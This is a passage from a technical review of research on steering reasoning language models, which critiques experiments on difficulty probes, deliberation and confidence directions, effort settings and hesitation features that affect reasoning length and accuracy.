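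The paper also gives the share of the link that runs through the readable difficulty, −38% on Codeforces and −137% on MATH, and infers that there is no mediation. But a negative share means that this route does have an effect, which works against the other routes. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example from epidemiology. More education raised women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, and by 13 points after adjustment for smoking, because educated women smoked less. The route through smoking therefore contributed about −11 points, or −550% of the total.

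### Steering during the thinking block

For the steering test, the team changed the activations while the model was reasoning. At one layer, for every token in the thinking block, they applied

h′ = h + ασd̂

Here σ is the standard deviation of the probe's training data along d̂, so α = 1 is a push of one standard deviation towards "harder". They compared d̂ with a random direction of the same size and with a direction orthogonal to d̂. The table gives the average reasoning length on Codeforces problems, as the paper reports it in tokens:

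| α | Difficulty direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 39,490 | 40,248 | 38,197 |
| −2 | 40,245 | 40,376 | 40,976 |
| −1 | 39,118 | 40,468 | 41,226 |
| −0.5 | 40,386 | 40,622 | 38,913 |
| 0 | 39,279 | 40,531 | 38,894 |
| +0.5 | 39,506 | 39,596 | 39,320 |
| +1 | 38,338 | 40,906 | 40,140 |
| +2 | 38,969 | 39,952 | 39,564 |
| +3 | 39,942 | 40,188 | 39,632 |

The α = 0 row shows the noise level, since none of its three runs were steered and their averages still differ by about 4%. No change in the first column is clearly larger than that.

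A linear fit to the first column has a slope of −85 tokens per unit of α, with a 95% interval from −382 to +212. At the upper end of that interval, moving from α = −3 to α = +3 lengthened the reasoning by about 1,300 tokens, or 3%. That is quite a tight limit for this direction, at this layer and over this range of strengths.

The shape of the path was much noisier. The correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32 in the three unsteered runs, so only a large change from steering would have been noticeable.

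The paper's general settings stop generation at 32,768 tokens, but every average length in the table is higher than that. The steering runs may have had a higher limit, or the table may count something other than tokens, such as characters. This wouldn't affect the comparison between columns unless many chains reached a limit, in which case longer reasoning could have gone unrecorded. The paper doesn't report how many steered chains reached a limit.

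The random and orthogonal directions are nearly the same control, because a random direction in 3,584 dimensions is almost orthogonal to d̂, with a typical cosine of only about 0.017. Both would be useful if steering along d̂ had changed the length, but a null result needs a positive control, such as a length direction applied at the same layer and strength. Without one, it isn't clear that *any* direction could have changed the length in this set-up. The choice of layer can matter a lot, as it did when Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B.

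### What the length correction may have removed

Sheng and colleagues' vector may have worked only because it contained a length signal, and a direction fitted to data with length regressed out is less likely to contain one. But if the model's difficulty estimate sets its reasoning length, regressing out length also removes the difficulty estimate, because the two vary together.

Suppose a model's activations contain two unrelated numbers, a and b. The first is the model's difficulty estimate, which sets reasoning length at exactly 1,000a tokens. The second has no effect on length but reflects something else that makes problems hard, so measured difficulty is a + b. Regressing length out of both the activations and the difficulty scores removes a and leaves b. The probe's direction in (a, b) coordinates is then (0, 1), and steering along it doesn't change length, even though the model's difficulty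 estimate completely determines length.

Epidemiologists call this overadjustment. Smit and colleagues explain that if a cause acts entirely through one variable, adjusting for that variable makes the estimated effect zero.

Real reasoning lengths also depend on things other than perceived difficulty, so the regression would remove only part of a, and the fitted direction could keep the rest. How much it keeps depends on how closely length follows the estimate. Gjølbye and colleagues don't report the angle between their direction and a length direction, which would help settle this.

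The safer way to factor out length is to estimate the length axis from equally hard problems, as described earlier for the mixed direction, because regressing on length across problems of every difficulty removes whatever difficulty and length have in common, including any part of the difficulty estimate that controls length.

### Probe weights as a steering vector

The direction also comes from a probe, and the best direction for reading a property is often poor for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models, from one optimised for prediction to a plain difference in means. They scaled each direction to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the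 difference in means did. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well.

A probe favours numbers that vary little among problems of similar difficulty, because those give the cleanest prediction. Suppose one number in the activations is 4 higher for hard problems than for easy ones, with a standard deviation of 4 within each group. A second number is only 1 higher, but its standard deviation is 0.5. The most accurate linear probe weights each number by its gap divided by its variance:

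(4/16, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)

Scaled to length 1, this direction is about (0.06, 1.00). With equal numbers of hard and easy problems, the standard deviation along it is 0.84, so α = 3 moves the activations by about (0.16, 2.5). That is 2.5 times the gap between hard and easy problems in the second number, but only 4% of the gap in the first. If the first number sets reasoning length, this apparently large push will have almost no effect on it. Steering with the difference in means, (4, 1), would move both numbers in proportion to their gaps.

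A ridge penalty makes a real probe less lopsided than this, and nobody has made Sadeghi and Becker's comparison for difficulty. Still, a push of three standard deviations along a probe's direction may be a weak push along whatever direction the model uses.

### Comparing the two experiments

The experiment that found a large effect differs from this one in almost every respect:

| | Sheng and colleagues | Gjølbye and colleagues |
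|---|---|---|
| Difficulty labels | MATH levels | Rasch scores from 32 models |
| Kind of direction | Difference in means | Ridge probe weights |
| Variation linked to length | Left in | Regressed out |
| Source of the activations | Opening think tag | Best-predicting point in the reasoning |
| Layers steered | All | One |
| Tokens steered | All | Thinking block only |
| Greatest strength | 0.2 times the hard–easy gap at each layer | 3 standard deviations |
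| Random-direction control | No | Yes |

Both teams steered the 7B distilled model on programming problems, which makes a rough comparison of strength possible. On the code-generation part of LiveCodeBench, Sheng and colleagues got these averages:

| λ | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 1,905 | 8,333 | 8,747 | 8,964 | 9,195 | 9,550 | 10,233 |

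Most of the effect comes from the strongest negative steering. Between λ = −0.05 and λ = +0.05, reasoning lengthened by only 5%. By the same rough estimate as before, even λ = 0.05, added at all 28 layers, comes to about 1.4 times the gap between easy and harder problems. The null experiment could have detected a 5% rise, but only narrowly, since its results exclude rises above about 3%. The two results don't conflict if steering by three standard deviations along d̂ at a single layer is weaker than adding λ = 0.05 at all 28.

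The paper doesn't give σ or the steered layer, so readers can't convert its α into Sheng and colleagues' λ. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) shows how misleading an uncalibrated steering strength can be. A push large enough to steer an 8B Qwen model was only 0.02 times the natural difference between groups of cases in Gemma-3-4B. It changed 13 of Gemma's 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random direction. A push of 0.55 times the natural difference changed 118. That paper recommends reporting how many outputs changed, so that readers can tell an ineffective direction from an intervention that was too weak. For long sampled chains of thought, which differ between runs anyway, the change in next-token probabilities would be a better measure.

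If real problems follow a bell curve along d̂, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the average, so the smaller push has the advantage of staying roughly within the range that the model normally encounters. Strong steering at every layer may go far beyond that range.

The choice of which tokens to steer also matters. If the model sets its response length at the end of the prompt, steering that starts inside the thinking block comes too late to change the difficulty estimate used to set it. Steering only the thinking block is a better test of whether the model keeps using its difficulty estimate as it reasons.

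### Readable but not used?

The difficulty encoding probably comes from training before the reasoning stage, although Gjølbye and colleagues interpret it and the shape of the path as independent consequences of reasoning training. In their own probes on Codeforces, difficulty was about as readable from the prompt in the models without reasoning training as in the reasoning models. On logic puzzles, during generation, it was more readable in the models without that training. Lugoloobi and Russell likewise found that probe scores hardly changed with distillation.

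A failure to steer along a direction also doesn't show that the model ignores the information there. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied failures of medical language models that a probe could detect but adding a fixed vector did not correct. Erasing the same information lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the models used that information or something entangled with it. Gjølbye and colleagues erased difficulty only from recordings, so they didn't test whether erasing it changes reasoning length.

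Their steering result counts against one version of the difficulty-sets-length account, in which the model repeatedly reads a difficulty signal in this part of its activations and writes more when the signal is higher. A difficulty estimate could still affect length before the thinking block, at another layer, or along a direction that the length correction removed. Sheng and colleagues' result shows that at least some of what separates hard problems from easy ones in the activations at the end of the prompt can affect length.

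The shared-causes account explains both results most simply. On this account, a vector changes how much the model writes only if it contains the length signal. But the experiments also differ in strength, layer and position, which could explain the contrast equally well. To test this, researchers could steer the 7B model with Sheng and colleagues' vector at every layer and token, then repeat the experiment with the length component subtracted and the strength matched. If the second vector also lengthened the reasoning, that would be evidence against the shared-causes account.

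## A deliberation direction kept apart from task complexity

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, steering along a difficulty direction with length factored out did not change reasoning length. *Separable Representations of Task Complexity and Deliberation in Reasoning Language Models* instead looks for a direction that controls how much a model deliberates but contains no information about task complexity. Subtracting that direction shortened reasoning by up to 22% on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and accuracy stayed within about 1% in most settings.

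### Asking for more thought or less

To find a deliberation direction, researchers give a model the same problem with two different instructions. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) describes a typical recipe, in which one prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and the other for a direct answer:

v = mean over problems of [ h(problem + "reason step by step") − h(problem + "answer directly") ]

Both prompts in each pair contain the same problem, so its actual difficulty and anything else that depends only on the problem cancel out. But the instructions differ in more than the amount of thinking requested, and those other differences don't cancel.

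Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, built a deliberation direction for the 7B distilled R1 model and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. They wrote two prompts for each of 200 GSM8K problems, one saying that the response must include a "detailed" reasoning process and the other a "concise" one. The direction is the average difference between the activations at the last token of the two prompts, before any reasoning.

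Du and colleagues then passed the direction through the model's output layer to see which words scored high. In the middle layers, these were words like "detailed" and "extensive", while the reverse direction gave "concise" and "shorter". They interpret this as a thinking budget. But "detailed" and "concise" are also the words that distinguish the two prompts, so the direction may partly represent the instruction in the prompt.

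Steering along the deliberation direction made responses longer, roughly in proportion to steering strength, when the team steered layers 8–15 of 28 in the R1 model or 11–22 of 36 in the Qwen model. Steering other groups of layers had less effect, and extending the range to neighbouring layers made the models more likely to produce broken language.

*Steering Under Compression* (2026) steers with a similar vector, derived from verbose and terse prompts. It leaves long failed chains out of the average length, which they would inflate, and counts them separately.

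Du and colleagues also looked at points where the model was about to write "Wait". Steering towards "detailed" made words like "but" more likely relative to words like "so" in the layers just after the steered ones, and made "Wait" more likely in the final layers. They call this a causal chain. Steering caused both changes, but the first may not have caused the second, since the added vector could have produced both directly. The word lists for the two stages also overlap, with "but" and "wait" on both. One could test the chain by steering while holding the intermediate layers at their normal values.

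Regardless of the mechanism, the vector affected whether the model reconsidered or moved on at that point in the text. This could lengthen reasoning even in a model that never plans how long to reason, which is consistent with the stop-or-continue account.

### Projecting out compliance and style

*Separable Representations* tries to remove what the instructions add besides deliberation. It estimates confound directions for components such as instruction compliance and style framing, then projects them out of the deliberation direction. A compliance direction could come, for example, from contrasting prompts that do and don't contain an instruction unrelated to thinking. If the confound directions are the columns of a matrix C, the standard formula for this projection is

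v⊥ = v − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀv

The result is perpendicular to every confound. Suppose v = (3, 4, 2), the compliance direction is (1, 0, 0) and the style direction is (1, 1, 0). The confounds span the first two coordinates, so projecting them out of v leaves (0, 0, 2).

Subtracting the two confounds one after the other doesn't work here because they aren't perpendicular. Removing compliance gives (0, 4, 2). Removing style from that gives (−2, 2, 2), which again has a compliance component.

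The projection can only remove confounds that the researchers thought to estimate. It may also remove too much, because if a model deliberates less partly by complying with "think briefly", removing the compliance component also removes part of the mechanism that reduces deliberation.

### Complexity levels on a curve

The paper then tests whether the cleaned direction overlaps with the model's encoding of complexity before reasoning begins. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and reports that the complexity levels lie in order along a U-shaped curve.

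A single difficulty direction would describe such a curve badly. Suppose the averages for five levels lie at (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (0, −2), (1, −1) and (2, 2). The step from Level 1 to Level 2 is (1, −3) and the step from Level 1 to Level 5 is (4, 0), so the cosine between them is only 0.32. Sheng and colleagues found cosines above 0.9 between steps like these at every layer, so the levels in their models lay much closer to a straight line. The two findings are compatible if the bend is slight, because a PCA plot often stretches its axes by different amounts, which can make a bend look larger than it is. PCA also tends to bend a smooth gradient into an arch.

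For a curve in a plane, a simple alignment test would measure how much of the deliberation direction lies in that plane. If p₁ and p₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the plane, the overlap is

overlap = (v̂·p₁)² + (v̂·p₂)²

where v̂ is the deliberation direction scaled to length 1. An overlap of 1 means that the direction lies entirely in the plane, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to it. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, a random direction has an expected overlap of 2/3,584, or about 0.06%. *Separable Representations* found no evidence of geometric entanglement between its cleaned direction and the curved complexity structure.

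The method partly explains this separation, because the deliberation direction comes from pairs that share the same problem. The directions could still have overlapped if "think carefully" made the model represent a problem as harder. The result is evidence against this, but only to the extent that the curve captures what the model represents about complexity. A non-linear probe classified complexity "above chance", which could mean anything from slightly better than guessing to very accurate.

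### What "separable" establishes

Two quantities can lie on perpendicular axes in one layer even though one of them controls the other later. Suppose that layer 10 stores complexity c and deliberation d separately, that layer 15 adds 2c to d, and that the model then writes 1,000 tokens for each unit of d:

| | c | d at layer 10 | d after layer 15 | Tokens | Tokens after subtracting 0.5 from d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
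| Easy problem | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Hard problem | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8,000 | 7,500 |

A geometric test at layer 10 finds no overlap between the deliberation direction d and task complexity, and steering along d shortens the reasoning without changing complexity. Yet complexity accounts for the entire 4,000-token gap in reasoning length between the problems. Separate representations are therefore compatible with both the view that difficulty determines reasoning length and the view that the two have shared causes.

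The steering result implies only that a model's deliberation can change without a push along its complexity representation. To test whether complexity normally affects deliberation, an experimenter would have to change the complexity signal in an early layer and measure the deliberation direction in later ones. In the toy model, raising c by 1 at layer 10 would raise d by 2 after layer 15.

Judging by the accuracy figures, the intervention seems to have done little harm, but 1% of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions is only about two, so a somewhat larger loss could easily have gone unnoticed. The intervention shortened reasoning less on code generation, so its effect varies with the kind of reasoning.

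### ERRV: a vector for short, correct answers

Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ERRV*, used difficulty in a different way, to choose the problems from which they built a vector. They sampled 16 answers per question, divided the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model was right, and drew questions from every level. For each question they took the shortest correct answer, y⁺, and the longest incorrect one, y⁻:

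v = mean over questions of [ h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) ]

Here h is the average activation over all the tokens of an answer at one layer. Questions that the model always or never solved drop out, because they can't supply both kinds of answer. To steer, the team added αv and then rescaled the activation to its original size:

h′ = (h + αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + αv‖

They also used the vector in reinforcement learning. The model practised on about 40,000 mathematics problems while the vector pushed it towards short, correct answers. The push faded to zero by the end of training, so that the model would learn to write this way unaided. A variant adds importance sampling, which reweights the practice answers to correct for the fact that the steered model, not the ordinary one, produced them. The table gives average response length and accuracy for the 1.5B distilled R1 model:

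| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 955 (77.9%) | 3,662 (75.4%) | 7,333 (20.8%) |
| Vector added, no training | 698 (76.4%) | 3,554 (79.4%) | 7,347 (23.5%) |
| After ERRV training | 720 (79.0%) | 2,175 (79.6%) | 4,888 (22.1%) |
| After training with reweighting | 824 (82.1%) | 2,598 (83.0%) | 6,426 (28.5%) |

Adding the vector without training shortened GSM8K responses by 27% and MATH500 responses by only 3%, which widened the relative gap in length between easier and harder problems. Training shortened GSM8K responses by 25% and MATH500 responses by 41%, which narrowed the gap. The AIME lengths are weaker evidence about the gap because the team limited the context to about 8,000 tokens, and the original model must often have reached that limit.

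The token limit also makes the accuracy gains harder to interpret. Sheng and colleagues measured 82.8% on MATH500 and 28.3% on AIME 2024 for the same model with 16,384 tokens and no intervention. Much of the improvement in the table may therefore come from finishing more answers within the limit. The 7B model had less to gain, and ERRV training shortened its responses by 23% but lowered its average accuracy by 2.6 points.

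ERRV doesn't distinguish difficulty from effort. Both answers in a pair are to the same question, so the question's difficulty cancels out, and the five levels only balance the sample. The vector doesn't isolate effort either, because the two answers differ in correctness as well as length. Comparing short and long *correct* answers to the same question would remove that confound.

### Built-in effort settings

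Some models have a built-in control for deliberation. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained these models to respond to a system-prompt keyword that sets the reasoning level, such as "Reasoning: low", and higher levels make the chain of thought longer on average.

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang ran both models at three effort levels on six sets of problems, including arithmetic, syllogisms and causal judgements, for which they had people's response times. On arithmetic, the models wrote about the same amount at high effort as at low effort. The difference was larger on logic and relational problems, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting limits how many tokens the models can use, while training has already fixed how they distribute tokens over problems.

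Their main evidence is that reasoning length followed human response times about equally well at every effort level. The average correlation, on a transformed scale, was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. The Bayes factors favoured no difference by a factor of about 2.4, short of the usual threshold of 3 for moderate evidence. Hu and Wang also note that a stable correlation is uninformative where the effort setting hardly changed reasoning length.

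A stable correlation doesn't imply a stable slope either. Suppose three problems take people 1, 2 and 4 seconds, and a model writes 100, 200 and 400 tokens on them at low effort and 100, 400 and 1,600 at high effort. On a logarithmic scale, the token counts correlate perfectly with the human times at both effort levels. But the hardest problem gets 4 times as many tokens as the easiest at low effort and 16 times as many at high effort.

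The effort setting has a modest effect on Hu and Wang's tasks but a much larger one elsewhere. In *BiasTrace* (2026), which studies socially biased answers, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning averaged 24 tokens at low effort, with a median of zero, and 86 at medium. OpenAI plots the two models' AIME 2025 results at the three effort levels on an axis that runs from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Limited evidence also suggests that effort matters most on hard problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on 160 questions. On the 52 that people found hardest, the model got 28 right at low effort and 36 at high effort, with no such advantage on the easiest third. The correlation between its reasoning length and human response times was similar at both levels (0.34 and 0.30). *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model with three effort levels,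 whose response lengths were fairly consistent at low and medium effort but varied widely at high effort. The paper suggests that the model may adjust to difficulty only at the high setting, although the wide spread alone doesn't show that the longer responses went to harder problems.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared eight models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort often raised overall success, but models failed some tasks that they solved at lower effort.

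No published study seems to have located the effort setting in gpt-oss's activations or steered it. The closest experiment used Qwen models, which have a control word that turns thinking off. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a single internal feature made these models reason in several steps even when the prompt contained that word. The paper describes the feature as a trigger for entering a reasoning mode, so it may control whether the model reasons but not how long it does so.

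Overriding the control word may also be easier than it sounds. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that, with thinking off, models with such a control word still wrote longer answers than an ordinary instruction-tuned model and still used reflective phrases. Steering may have strengthened a tendency to reason that the control word had weakened but not removed.

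## Confidence, hesitation and backtracking directions during reasoning

An effort setting applies to a whole response, but on the stop-or-continue account, length depends on many decisions during reasoning to accept a result, check it or start again. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) steered these decisions with a vector built from the model's stated confidence. Steering towards confidence shortened the models' reasoning and made them backtrack less, meaning that they returned less often to earlier work to check or revise it.

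### Answer proposals

The team studied answer proposals, which are sentences where a model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop, such as "So the answer is 113" but not "maybe it's 113". They sampled chains of thought from three 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen3-32B and the distilled R1 model) on AIME 2026, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks, and used a language model to find the proposals.

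Between 84% and 89% of chains contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed it five to nine times on average before stopping. *DyCon* also found that the correct answer first appeared 33% of the way through the median QwQ-32B chain and 43% of the way through the median Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 chain.

The number of proposals hardly depends on difficulty, as these averages from Cheng and colleagues' counts show:

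| Proposals per chain | GSM8K | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Olmo therefore stopped at about one proposal in ten on both primary-school and competition problems, although its AIME responses were roughly eight times as long. Nearly all the extra length comes before the first proposal or between proposals. Some of it is longer calculation, and some may be failed attempts that never reached an answer. Decisions made right after a proposal can't explain most of the length–difficulty slope, so if decisions during reasoning explain it, most of them must come earlier.

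### A direction from stated confidence

After each proposal, the team inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. A model that gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2 has a stated confidence of 7.7. The team then split the proposals at the median confidence and computed the difference in means, high confidence minus low, at the last inserted token.

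They steered at one point in the network and measured strength relative to the typical size of the activations there, so α = 0.1 adds a vector one-tenth as long as a typical activation. For comparison, they built a commitment direction by taking the average activation at each chain's final proposal and subtracting the average at earlier proposals.

They first steered only the last token of a proposal, with α = ±1, and measured the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But". Steering towards confidence lowered this probability by 22 to 34 percentage points, and steering away from it raised it by 36 to 42 points. The commitment direction had a similar effect on backtracking, but switching its sign changed stated confidence by only about 1 point, compared with 4 to 6 points for the confidence direction. The two directions are almost perpendicular, with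 an average cosine of 0.03, so there is evidently more than one way to make a model stop backtracking.

High-confidence proposals tend to come later in a reasoning chain, so the confidence direction might have captured position rather than confidence. Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction from groups of proposals with matching positions, and the new version kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

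Problem difficulty may also be a confound. The median split pools proposals from different problems, so the high-confidence group probably includes more proposals from easy problems. The vector could then be partly a difficulty direction with its sign reversed, and the result would also fit the account in which difficulty determines length. Comparing confident and unconfident proposals within the same chain would remove this confound.

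### Steering after a proposal

The team then had each model continue from 500 proposals and steered every new token. The table shows the strengths they selected for each model. The changes in tokens and proposals are for proposals before the final one, while the accuracy changes (in percentage points) cover all 500:

| Model | α | Remaining tokens | Further proposals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
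| Olmo 3 32B | +0.75 | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | −0.25 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.25 | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.25 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| R1-distilled 32B | +0.5 | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| R1-distilled 32B | −0.1 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |

Reversing the sign of α reverses the effect, but only at moderate strengths. At α = +0.75, Qwen wrote 2,170 more tokens instead of fewer and lost 13.6 points of accuracy, so steering this strongly seems to have damaged the model. The experiment didn't include a random vector for comparison. This matters most for the lengthening, because another experiment, described below, found that random noise can also make a reasoning model write "Wait" more often.

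Although accuracy stayed stable, steering Olmo towards confidence made it correct fewer of its mistakes and abandon fewer of its correct answers, two effects that partly cancel. On problems where the model had also proposed the right answer at some point, it went from a wrong proposal to the right answer in 16% of unsteered continuations and 11% of steered ones. On problems where it sometimes finished with a wrong answer, it abandoned a correct proposal for a wrong answer 7% of the time without steering and 4% with it.

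It is less clear that the models normally use this direction to decide when to stop. Without steering, the projection of a proposal's activation onto the direction had a rank correlation with stopping of 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, but zero in the distilled model, even though steering works in that model too. Cheng and colleagues give the same caution. They also noticed that some chains end with the model settling for an answer because it has already spent so long on the problem.

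### Steering from the start

In practice, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will be. The team therefore steered the whole response at α = 0.1, and then tried waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens. These are the average changes over the five benchmarks:

| Model | Length, from the start | Accuracy, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
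| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 | −7.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −8.4% | −0.4 | −3.0% | +0.4 |
| R1-distilled 32B | −20.0% | −1.2 | −10.4% | −0.7 |

Olmo's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8% when steering began immediately, but only to 79.2% when it was delayed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes the model commit too soon when backtracking would have helped. The AIME results are weak evidence for this, because the 5-point drop is only six answers out of 120, with a 95% interval of −13.3 to +2.5 points. In the distilled model, the delay made the loss larger, with accuracy falling from 63.3% to 60.8% under immediate steering and to 58.3% under delayed steering. Olmo's average loss across all five benchmarks is more reliable, with an interval of −4.3 to −0.5 points. Part of the recovery with delayed steering is automatic, because a delay of 5,000 tokens leaves most GSM8K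 responses unsteered.

Immediate steering shortened GSM8K responses by a larger fraction than AIME responses in all three models. In Olmo, the reductions were about 22% on GSM8K and 9% on AIME, so the relative gap in length between easy and hard problems widened. Judging by the proposal counts, the larger reduction on GSM8K is probably because repeated checks of a finished answer take up more of a short chain, so removing some of them shortens it by a larger fraction.

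### Hesitation features

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, looked for what makes a reasoning model write "Wait". They compared the 7B distilled R1 model with its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained a small network, called a transcoder adapter, alongside each of the parent's feed-forward layers to reproduce the change that reasoning training had made to that layer. The adapters split the change into about 229,000 features, each active on only some tokens.

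In one AIME problem, the model had correctly reached the answer 70 after about 1,100 tokens, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction mainly to hesitation features, which promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and template features, which are active only on the formatting tokens around the question. Neither the number 70 nor any adapter feature for checking or doubt contributed noticeably. They infer that reasoning training added something closer to a reflex than to a check of the answer, though the parent model's layers might still do some checking.

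They then removed all 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features, 2.5% of the total. The rate of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, as expected, since the team had selected most of the features for promoting such words. But responses also became less than half as long, falling from 7,200 tokens to 3,200 on AMC 2023 problems, for example. Changing 50,000 random features, a much stronger control than most steering studies use, had a smaller effect.

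Removing hesitation halved the length of responses without changing accuracy on MATH500, AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26% to 20%. This result is for the parent model with adapters, which is less accurate than the real distilled model. Suppressing the same features in the distilled model by a cruder method also shortened responses, but accuracy dropped somewhat more.

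The reverse experiment started from a hybrid that combines the reasoning model's attention layers with the parent's feed-forward layers and reasons only briefly. Adding the template features alone gave 0.2 "waits" per 1,000 tokens, and adding the hesitation features alone gave 1.5. Adding both restored the full rate of 5.5 and about three-quarters of the response length.

The template features could connect hesitation to something the model computes before it reasons. Some are active on tokens that come before the question, so they can't depend on it. Others are active at the opening think tag, where Sheng and colleagues could predict reasoning length. If those features were more active on harder questions, the prompt would be setting how readily the model hesitates. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the features' activity varies with the question.

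Other evidence suggests that hesitation can reflect a real change in the answer a model is heading towards. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning. On easy general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, but the models kept writing. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. Within a response, however, backtracking did not consistently happen at the same moment as the shift.

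### Vectors for backtracking and uncertainty

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) derives steering vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example and other behaviours. The team had GPT-4o label passages of reasoning from distilled R1 models by behaviour. Each behaviour's vector is the average activation on its passages, including the token just before each passage, minus the average over all the reasoning. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking or uncertainty vector increased the share of text showing that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share. The team capped every response at 1,000 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning length.

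Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran the distilled 8B model's chains of thought through its parent, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a vector from the parent's activations 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began. Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. Neither this vector nor one computed from the distilled model's own activations had that effect when added to the parent. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

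Reasoning training therefore seems to have given an existing representation a new effect. Something similar could have happened with difficulty, which Lugoloobi and Russell could read roughly as well in parent models as in distilled ones. Ward and colleagues' vector is not well described as the model's switch for backtracking, because in unsteered reasoning the direction is present much of the time and doesn't line up cleanly with where the model backtracks. Gaussian noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though much less than the vector did. In a short account of the same work, Ward and colleagues report testing whether the direction means something like "uncertainty", without a clear answer.

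Strengthening features that make "wait" less likely can still lengthen a model's reasoning. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) identified features in the same 8B model that raise or lower the probability of "wait", and strengthened four of them, one at a time, over the first 100 tokens of 100 MATH500 responses. Three of the four normally lower the probability of "wait", but strengthening them lengthened the median response by 21% to 39%, with accuracy close to the original 81%. Those features seem to make the model restart or express doubt in other words. Strengthening the fourth, which normally promotes "wait", added 45% to the length and cut accuracy to 61%.

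### SEAL: steering at paragraph breaks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, steered only at the points where a model begins a new thought. They split each chain at its blank lines and used key phrases to sort the pieces into execution (working on the problem), reflection (checking) and transition (trying another approach). Their vector is a difference in means, execution minus the other two types, measured at the paragraph breaks. They added it at one layer, and only at paragraph breaks, so it acted when the model was about to continue, check or change course. The table gives results on MATH500 for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and for ordinary sampling:

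| R1-distilled model | Greedy, accuracy | Greedy, tokens | Sampled, accuracy | Sampled, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 67.0% → 78.0% | 4,526 → 3,154 | 79.9% → 81.6% | 4,021 → 2,976 |
| 7B | 85.8% → 89.4% | 3,389 → 2,661 | 89.7% → 91.3% | 3,334 → 2,695 |

The paper's headline gain of 11 points comes from greedy decoding. With sampling, the unsteered 1.5B model scores 79.9%, and the gain shrinks to 1.7 points. Greedy decoding probably made the small model recheck its work in loops, which SEAL broke. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) estimate in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that even a perfect rule for when to stop would add at most 1.8 points for a 1.5B model and 2.5 for a 7B one, so an 11-point gain from less rechecking alone would be surprising. The token savings are more consistent, at 19% to 30% with both kinds of decoding.

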